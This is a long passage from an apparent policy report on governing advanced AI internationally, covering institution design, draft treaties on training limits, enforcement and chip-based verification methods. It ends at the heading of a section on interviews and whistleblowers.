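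Companies have a stronger claim to contest decisions against them than to vote on the rules. An order to withdraw a model could destroy years of work, and it could be based on an inspector's mistake. Under Gutierrez's plan, a developer could challenge a warning before arbitrators but could not vote on the rules behind it.

### Who pays?

Chowdhury proposes that all companies that build or use generative AI fund the body without attaching conditions. The companies that create the risk would then pay for its oversight, and they could provide much more money than most governments would. The payments would have to be compulsory, because if companies could stop paying whenever they disliked a decision, the body would soon start avoiding such decisions.

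Government funding has the same weakness when one country pays a large share. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, members approved a 2026–27 budget about a fifth smaller than first planned. An AI inspectorate that depended on American money would struggle to rule against an American company. A levy that several countries collected under their own laws would be safer, because no single government or company could cut it off.

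International AI institutions would need very different amounts of funding. A scientific panel needs money for a secretariat and travel. CERN receives a little over 1 billion Swiss francs a year from its members, far less than a leading AI company now spends on computing. A joint AI project with CERN's budget could do useful safety research but could not build frontier models.

### Guarding against capture and abuse

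Companies or a powerful state might capture an institution for their own ends, and its own leaders might abuse their powers. Dafoe warns of two extremes, totalitarian capture and tyranny of the majority. He lists defences that countries already use at home, including free elections, independent courts, constitutional rights and the division of power. For AI, dividing power might mean that one body writes the standards, another inspects and a third hears appeals, so that a company with influence over the first would still be subject to the other two.

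Gomes proposes more specific safeguards for any institution that could restrict the use of chips. He cites warnings that governments could use such controls against inconvenient research, commercial rivals or political opponents. Several parties would have to approve any shutdown, much as arming a nuclear weapon requires more than one authorised person. The institution would record each action in a log that independent auditors could read and nobody could secretly alter. Civil society groups would have seats and could challenge decisions. The institution's powers would expire unless members renewed them.

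These safeguards make mistakes and abuse less likely, but some also make the institution slower. If a shutdown needs the approval of five governments, any one of them can protect a dangerous project by refusing. Expiry dates protect members from outdated rules, but a state that wanted to escape the rules could block their renewal. Members could therefore let a majority renew a compute limit but require much broader consent for any new power of coercion.

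Nobody has tested these arrangements on an institution with its own superintelligent system. Courts and auditors can restrain officials partly because soldiers and civil servants obey the courts. If AI did most of the soldiers' and civil servants' work, that restraint would depend on whom the AI obeyed.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries can't train a frontier model. The 2024 study of public cloud centres that Gomes cites also found that China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with AI processors, while the rest of the world had 52. It divides countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. The study doesn't count private or government computers.

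Access to finished models is spreading faster than the ability to build them. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, a leading model in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, according to figures cited by Gomes. A school in a poor country can now afford AI that was expensive a few years ago, but it still depends on a foreign company's prices and rules unless it can run an openly released model on its own machines.

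"Sharing the benefits" can mean giving countries money, as under the windfall clause, or free use of models, or compute of their own. A government could easily spend money on needs other than AI, which may be what its people prefer. Shared models would help sooner but could make countries dependent on the provider. Compute would give countries more independence but would also give more of them the means to train dangerous models.

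Hosted access is a compromise in which an international body would keep the weights on its own computers and let members use the model over the internet, with checks for misuse. Thieves would have fewer copies to steal, but members would have to trust the host to keep the service running and not to spy on them. Trusting the host would be easier if several regions had their own data centres. Gomes similarly suggests that bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN in South-East Asia and Mercosur in South America could verify compliance in their own regions, so that wealthy countries don't do all the checking.

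Once AI has made companies and rich countries much richer, they will have more to give away but may be less willing to give it. Dafoe suggests securing commitments to redistribute this future wealth before anyone knows who will have it. A government can see such a commitment as insurance against ending up without a leading developer. This argument gets weaker as it becomes clearer who the leaders are, and it is probably weaker in 2026 than in 2018.

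Countries without frontier developers have some bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and large importers can refuse products that break their rules. Poorer countries with neither asset depend more on votes and joint negotiation. They also bear part of the risk, so they have a claim to a say even if they have nothing to trade for it.

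Ho and colleagues suggest that an international institution could share AI only with countries that accept its rules. This would give smaller countries a reason to join, but the countries whose participation matters most for safety already have the technology. It would also be harsh to withhold a medical AI model from people whose government refused to join, so some benefits should probably be unconditional.

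### Starting small or starting with everyone

A few states can agree faster than all 193 UN members. Ho and colleagues think that urgent risks may need a small group at first, either of states with frontier developers or of like-minded states with relevant expertise. They also warn that countries left out may be harder to recruit later, because others would already have written the organisation's rules.

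A universal body avoids that resentment but may agree only on what its least willing member accepts. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposes an International AI Organisation that would begin as a forum for debate in a neutral country and gain regulatory powers as support grew. This would make it easier to join at first, but the forum may never gain those powers, and AI could advance a long way before it does.

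Which countries found an institution matters more than how many do. In 2021 a US national commission on AI proposed a coalition of democracies to coordinate technology policy and provide alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. Such a coalition could agree on common standards, but China would have good reason to see it as part of the AI race. Maas and Villalobos report that some researchers argue a regime without China could be fractured and ineffective. A group of just the United States and China would cover most frontier development, although other countries might suspect the two of protecting their lead.

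Institutions with different functions can also start with different members. A scientific body gains credibility from broad membership and loses little if some members are slow to respond. Limits on frontier training require the participation of the states that host the developers, and could begin with those states if others had a clear right to join and to see inspection results. Benefit sharing should include countries without developers from the beginning, because it is meant to serve them. A joint project to build the most advanced AI is the riskiest to start with a small group, because its founders could gain a lasting advantage before others could join.

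## What would a treaty on advanced AI say?

A treaty on advanced AI would need clauses on what it covers, what it forbids, who is exempt, and what happens when a state breaks the rules or wants to leave. Existing proposals differ most on whether to stop AI from becoming more capable or let development continue under conditions.

### Four proposals

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written the most detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles with commentary. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The team accepts that governments are not yet willing to sign the agreement, and describes the numbers in it as best guesses.

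*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty. Developers could keep building more capable models, but would have to pause if public auditors found the risk unacceptable. The paper lists provisions but does not provide a full legal text.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international agency had confirmed that the country regulates frontier AI properly.

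The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never be allowed to do, and to enforce those limits. Its suggestions include a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

### Scope and definitions

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so their treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded its limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove a developer's intent, but the treaty would depend heavily on setting the right limits.

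Their definition of AI is deliberately broad. If the treaty covered only today's methods, researchers could switch to a new method and continue. They acknowledge that the definition might include harmless software, such as spellcheckers, until someone narrows it.

Belfield largely avoids the problem by proposing to regulate physical objects, namely chips. His proposal would cover about one in 400,000 chips, so most of the electronics industry would be unaffected. Red lines that prohibit a particular use also avoid the problem. For example, a ban on AI control of nuclear launches is clear without measuring the AI's capability.

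Scholefield and colleagues would ideally like a treaty to cover military projects, which the Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act leave out. The MIRI draft also covers them, but foreign inspectors could have less access to sensitive sites.

### What would trigger the duties?

The MIRI draft bases its restrictions mainly on the amount of compute in a training run. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that further train existing models. Other runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller runs would not.

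The 10<sup>24</sup> limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and requires safety evaluations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained with about three times that much computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

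Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, suggested by the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10<sup>25</sup>, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues give no number and would let national AI safety institutes set and revise it. Leaving the number open would make the treaty easier to sign, but governments would not know how strict a limit they were accepting.

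A trigger based on what a model can do would be more direct, but developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it. Tests after training can also be hard to interpret. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer a test's biology questions correctly but be unable to guide a beginner through making a weapon, which is much harder.

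A treaty must also settle whether regulators have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers have to prove that it is safe. Righetti assumes the burden will fall on regulators, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil would put it on developers, as other high-risk industries do, though they admit that full proof of safety is not yet possible. Scholefield and colleagues would also have developers convince the safety institutes that the risk is acceptable. This choice could matter more than the compute limit, because when the evidence is unclear, development continues only if regulators have the burden of proof.

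### Duties and exemptions

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to disclose its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to bring every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

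The most contentious duty is to prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would need 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval.

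Restricting research has some precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. AI research would be harder to contain, because far more people already know how to do it.

The conditional treaty would require less. Public auditors with access to a model's inner workings would test it during development, and accredited private firms would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would not ban any research in itself.

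Both proposals allow ordinary uses of AI. The body that runs the MIRI agreement could permit training for medicine, self-driving cars or safety tests, even above the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, unless the United States or China objected. Research on specific applications would remain unrestricted.

The proposals differ on whether to exempt an international laboratory from limits on training compute. The treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, another campaigner for AI safety, would let only a joint laboratory train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and would ban everyone from training models above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues propose no such exemption. An unsafe model would be just as dangerous if an international laboratory owned it, but a joint laboratory would give states another reason to join the treaty.

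### Reasons to join

Belfield's main incentive for countries to join is access to chips. The best AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that refused to join could not rely for long on those it already had. Many steps in making advanced AI chips are done by only one to three companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of governments could start the scheme. By comparison, the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology, each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

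Belfield lists several drawbacks. Countries left out would try to smuggle chips, make their own or train models with fewer of them. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a division like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states. China might see the agreement as hostile, although Belfield argues that it would at least offer a way out of existing export controls. He wrote this in September 2024, when he expected Chinese companies to need years or decades to replace foreign chips.

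The incentive is strong for countries that import chips and have no substitute. It is weak for the United States, whose companies design most of them, and it will weaken for China as Chinese chips improve.

The MIRI draft uses the same incentive, since only members could own large groups of AI chips, and they would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, partly because Hoffman and colleagues found that trade treaties have the best record.

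### What happens after a violation?

A state accused of breaking the MIRI agreement would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's Executive Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate if the action met the treaty's conditions.

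This procedure has a serious gap because the council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. Neither could be found in violation unless it voted against itself. If one suspected the other of cheating, it could still attack a data centre on its own judgement, and the same divided council would review the attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters cheating better than a vague one, but a mistaken accusation between two nuclear powers could itself cause a catastrophe.

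The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would deny that this covers a training run that might one day lead to superintelligence. Members of a treaty also cannot give up rights on behalf of a country that never joined.

Under Belfield's milder penalty, members would stop selling advanced chips to a country that broke the rules and could resume once it complied. The country could keep using its existing chips for a time, so the penalty would be too slow to stop a dangerous training run already under way. But governments would be much more willing to use it than to bomb a data centre. Scholefield and colleagues leave each government to enforce the rules at home and list no penalty for a government that doesn't.

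### Changing the treaty, leaving it and bringing it into force

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council could also amend the treaty by consensus, and the amendments would bind every member, so a country such as Brazil or India could face new restrictions it had no vote on. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, gives all its members a vote on tighter limits.

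A state that withdrew from the treaty could resume training with the chips it had kept. Its "breakout time", the time it would need to gain a decisive advantage, might be short. The MIRI draft therefore requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing state would have to give up or destroy its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving.

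Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear weapons program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention the option of installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Each country would then have to trust the other not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

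The draft's 120-day deadlines run from its entry into force, but no article specifies when that would be. The conditions for entry into force can delay a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and 30 years later it is still not in force because several have not ratified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 others, and entered into force in less than two years. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states. Either country could then block the treaty, but a treaty without them would not bind the countries that build most frontier models.

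### A framework convention or firm limits at once?

States could put all these clauses into one treaty with firm limits, or start with a framework convention and add the limits in later protocols. The MIRI draft takes the first approach. Scholefield and colleagues report that Maas and Villalobos recommend a framework convention because it could cover safety, research, standards and benefit sharing together, with precise duties only where states and scientists were ready for them. Maas and Villalobos worry that separate treaties would fragment the law on AI. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues lists nine protocols that could follow a framework convention.

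The main danger is that the protocols arrive late or never. A protocol with firm limits followed the 1985 ozone convention after about two and a half years. The Kyoto Protocol followed the 1992 climate convention after five years, but it entered into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. AI is developing so quickly that a delay like the one on climate would be very harmful.

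Maas and Villalobos would reduce this danger by listing the protocols in the convention, with deadlines for negotiating them, and by creating the inspection body from the start. The 1976 Barcelona Convention on pollution in the Mediterranean went further. States adopted it together with two protocols, and a state had to join at least one protocol to join the convention. A rule like this would suit AI better than a framework alone, because every member would immediately accept at least one specific duty.

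A treaty with firm limits would work faster if the important states signed it, but few are ready to. Scher and colleagues therefore describe a possible staged path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and secure communication channels. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would adopt the full agreement only after testing ways to check compliance. Other researchers doubt that any treaty is feasible soon and would instead strengthen existing bodies and voluntary commitments.

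### Turning Asilomar's Principle 22 into a duty

Asilomar Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself. To turn this into law, negotiators would have to define the activity, decide what triggers the measures, and specify what the developer must do.

The table shows how each type of treaty might do this. The numbers in the framework column are invented for illustration, except for the 60 days, which is the shorter of the two waiting periods Amodei suggested for legislation. The other column follows the MIRI draft.

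| Element | Framework convention with a protocol | Treaty with firm limits |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Keep AI that helps build its successors under human control | Allow nothing that materially advances towards superintelligence |
| Trigger | AI leads more than 20% of a developer's AI research | A new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or any prohibited research |
| Developer's duty | Notify the regulator, and wait 60 days before using a new frontier model in AI research | Stop |
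| Evidence | Research records, and the dates when training ended and research use began | Chip monitoring, and interviews with researchers |
| Start | When enough states ratify the protocol | When the treaty enters into force |

In the framework version, the general duty would bind members at once, but each government could interpret it as it liked until there was a protocol. The protocol's 20 per cent trigger would be hard to apply because someone has to judge who "led" a piece of research, and Anthropic has used its own models to judge this. The waiting period depends mainly on two dates, which an inspector could check against computer logs. A protocol could therefore start by requiring every frontier developer to wait, and add a trigger based on AI's share of the research once there was a reliable way to measure it.

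The red lines campaign suggests a simpler rule, a ban on AI that can significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. But if a company's own manager could give that authorisation, the rule would hardly restrain a company that wanted to go ahead.

The MIRI draft has no separate article on recursive self-improvement, but it would block the process by banning both the large training run that produces the next model and the research that makes the run more effective, whether done by people or AI systems. It gives less attention to controlling the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues thought that the models available in August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up AI development much. They warned that once such models existed, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training, which would require more intrusive monitoring. A year later, by Anthropic's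 estimate, its models were leading a quarter of its AI research. A new version of the draft would probably need a clause on using models for AI research.

### What governments asked for in 2026

On 21 September, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, a group of countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration on frontier AI. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the declaration calls for binding international oversight by governments instead of self-regulation by companies, and that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed it. The Future of Life Institute counts 22 countries. Its president, Aguirre, welcomed the week's calls for action but wanted practical measures (*Statement*, 2026).

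The declaration calls for binding oversight but is not itself binding. It records the signatories' position, and a government could later oppose such oversight without breaking any law.

Singapore, which had joined the declaration, went a little further on 26 September. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments "must explore all options", including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". This commits Singapore only to discussing the idea. Garekar reports no draft text or date for negotiations.

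Balakrishnan wanted new rules to require rigorous tests of AI systems before release, set clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ensure that people can intervene when systems misbehave. He also suggested an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union. But he thought the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake made it too late to call for a halt, so his convention would be closer to the conditional treaty than to MIRI's. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common international legal framework. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week.

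In November, the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, called for a multilateral risk management framework. That could mean anything from shared guidelines to a treaty, and the call does not oblige anyone to create or follow one.

Aguirre asked countries to act without waiting for a treaty. Each would license AI companies, hold them liable for harm, exclude unsafe ones from its market and halt work on recursive self-improvement. A country acting alone could use the first three measures to influence foreign companies that want its customers. A halt to recursive self-improvement would have little effect except in the few countries where frontier developers work.

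### Objections to a treaty

Critics say it is too early to write definitions and limits into law. The link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, and it could change. Some models already improve their answers by using more compute after training, which a limit on training compute does not count. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they reply that nobody can predict abilities well enough and that waiting for better measures could mean acting only after someone has trained a dangerous model. This is a good reason to start with an imperfect limit that officials can change quickly, but it does little to justify any particular number.

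A related worry is that temporary restrictions would become permanent. The MIRI agreement would have no end date, and either the United States or China could veto any relaxation. If one of them benefited from the halt, that country could keep it in place long after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues see the veto as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have built a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. But they leave the exact conditions open.

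Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it is less convincing against the conditional treaty, which would also restrain companies and would involve less surveillance of researchers.

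A halt would also delay benefits, such as medical discoveries that need more capable general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues accept this delay because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they point out that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could reasonably prefer to let development continue under audit. Scher and colleagues also concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough.

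Finally, countries outside the treaty could catch up with its members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, another developer would probably do so within a couple of years. They propose bringing in nearly every country and denying advanced chips to the rest. This would work only as long as frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Belfield says that his proposal would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed that need. Both plans would become harder to carry out if governments waited, because algorithms would improve and more chips would spread.

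## How could states check that others comply?

Unless states can check on one another, a treaty that limits AI training will restrain only those that would have held back anyway. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. In the assurance game described earlier, a company preferred restraint only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to comply, and a government would need similar confidence. Most plans for verification start with compute.

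### Why compute?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. A large training run is detectable because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can withhold chips from buyers they distrust, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email. Compute is also countable, so a treaty can set a limit in FLOP and inspectors can check training runs against it.

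The concentrated supply chain that Belfield would use to restrict chip exports would also help inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that three other companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new frontier AI chip. This advantage may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

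Compute is only a proxy for danger. Inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, but this would not show that the resulting model was safe.

### How long would a forbidden training run take?

The length of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, which is the share of their maximum speed that the run achieves in practice:

time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

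Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and achieves 40 per cent utilisation. The chips together perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, so a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days. Inspectors who came every six months would arrive at least once during the longer run but could miss the shorter one.

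Better training methods shorten these times. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, after three years a developer needs 1/27 of the original compute, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Chips | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with today's methods | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for the same capability three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 107 days |
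| 10,000 | 289 days | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 1 day |

How fast algorithms improve is uncertain. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, close to the threefold rate cited in MIRI's draft treaty. But their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. After three years, the run that took 289 days on 10,000 chips would take two days at the fast end and 49 days at the slow end. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may improve at a different rate.

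Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit without knowing in advance how fast. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tracking a broad set of capability tests and lowering the limit whenever a new model matches an older one with less compute. This would tie the limit to evidence, but regulators would always be reacting to a model someone had already trained.

Lower limits bring more companies, universities and eventually ordinary computer owners under the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same capabilities.

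### What would inspectors have to establish?

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 50,000 chips and reports that 30,000 of them trained a medical model while the rest served customers. Inspectors would need to know whether the chips did that work and whether the medical model met the agreed rules. They would also have to check that the site ran no other large jobs and that the country had no undeclared data centres.

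Baker and colleagues organised their analysis around these four checks, drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. A state needs only one gap to cheat, so a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part. For example, if inspectors would catch false records 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, a careful state that wanted to cheat would hide a data centre.

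One proposal has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices that record either the data passing between chips or physical measurements such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, so a flaw in one type of chip would not stop an engineer from reporting a violation.

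### Keeping track of chips

A chip registry would give every AI chip an ID and record its owner and location from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors could then visit data centres, check a random sample of chips against the registry, and leave cameras to record whether anyone removes chips. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think such inspections could start immediately if governments let inspectors in.

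Chips already in use are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The data centres it had identified held only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the others, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough to build the 10,000-chip cluster described above.

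Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow the location down to a region. The method works only if the key the chip uses to sign its replies stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

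CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a central system of this type, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The report considers the cost manageable but significant. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

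The United States may soon require some form of location check. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

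The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would let officials choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who can predict an inspection can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, and it would apply equally to inspections under a treaty.

The American system would be a useful trial of the technology, but it would not verify a treaty, because it would cover chips sent to other countries and give those countries no information about the much larger stock of AI chips in the United States. To verify a treaty, an international body would have to run the servers, or each side would need its own.

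Governments can also require cloud companies to check who their customers are. The US administration is preparing such a rule for foreign data centres with the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*. These checks can reveal a buyer hidden behind an intermediary, but they do not cover a state that uses its own computers.

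### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can photograph a data centre without the host country's permission. A large one is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with the power of 10,000 H100s may occupy only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers that would be very unusual on other buildings of that size. Smaller sites look less distinctive, as the table shows. The table's last column applies the chip speed and utilisation assumed above to the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

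| Size in H100s | Power use | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting data centres works fairly well down to about 10,000 H100s and quickly gets worse below that. This cut-off rests on a single study, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the study did not involve owners who were trying to hide their data centres. If owners were hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000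 H100s.

Electricity records have the same weakness at small scales. They show steady, heavy use, but aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency miners also use power that way. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

A strict treaty is therefore harder to verify than a lenient one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach the highest limit, which gives whistleblowers and spies a long time to expose it. The same site would reach the lowest limit in three days. This helps explain why the MIRI draft would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

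### Checking what the chips did

An inspector in a data centre can count the chips but cannot see what they are calculating. One solution is compute accounting, in which the owner declares every large job and the inspector checks whether the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were running.

Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, and an inspector can explain 95 per cent of the 7.2 million chip-hours. The unexplained 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At that rate, the unexplained total would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after two months but take 16 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The same margin of error could therefore be harmless under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but make a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> impossible to verify.

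The inspector also has to test whether the declarations are true. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, and they could keep these copies with a record of the data used between one and the next. The inspector would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy at the start of each, and check that the result approximately matched the copy at the end. If 5 per cent of the intervals were falsely recorded and the test always exposed a false record, checking 60 intervals would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

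The test would not be perfect, because a cheat might fake convincing records of work that never took place. Ansari says nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure, and rates the method as needing research.

Devices attached to the chips could independently measure power use or data traffic, and inspectors would investigate if the readings did not fit the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's data traffic as raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster. The method does not need processors that both sides trust, which would help rivals that suspect each other's hardware.

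Software can already recognise AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, according to results Ansari cites. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the training.

Features inside the chips could reveal the most. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, and a treaty might require future chips to sign a record of them. Another feature, secure boot, is meant to ensure a chip runs only approved system software. But these features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protective technologies in 2024 alone. Some hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and by Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

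Separate devices avoid some of this expense because engineers could add them to existing chips. One design surrounds the chip and a small supervising processor with a case that erases secret keys if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years, but Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the design, think strong physical security could take several years.

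### Interviews and whistleblowers

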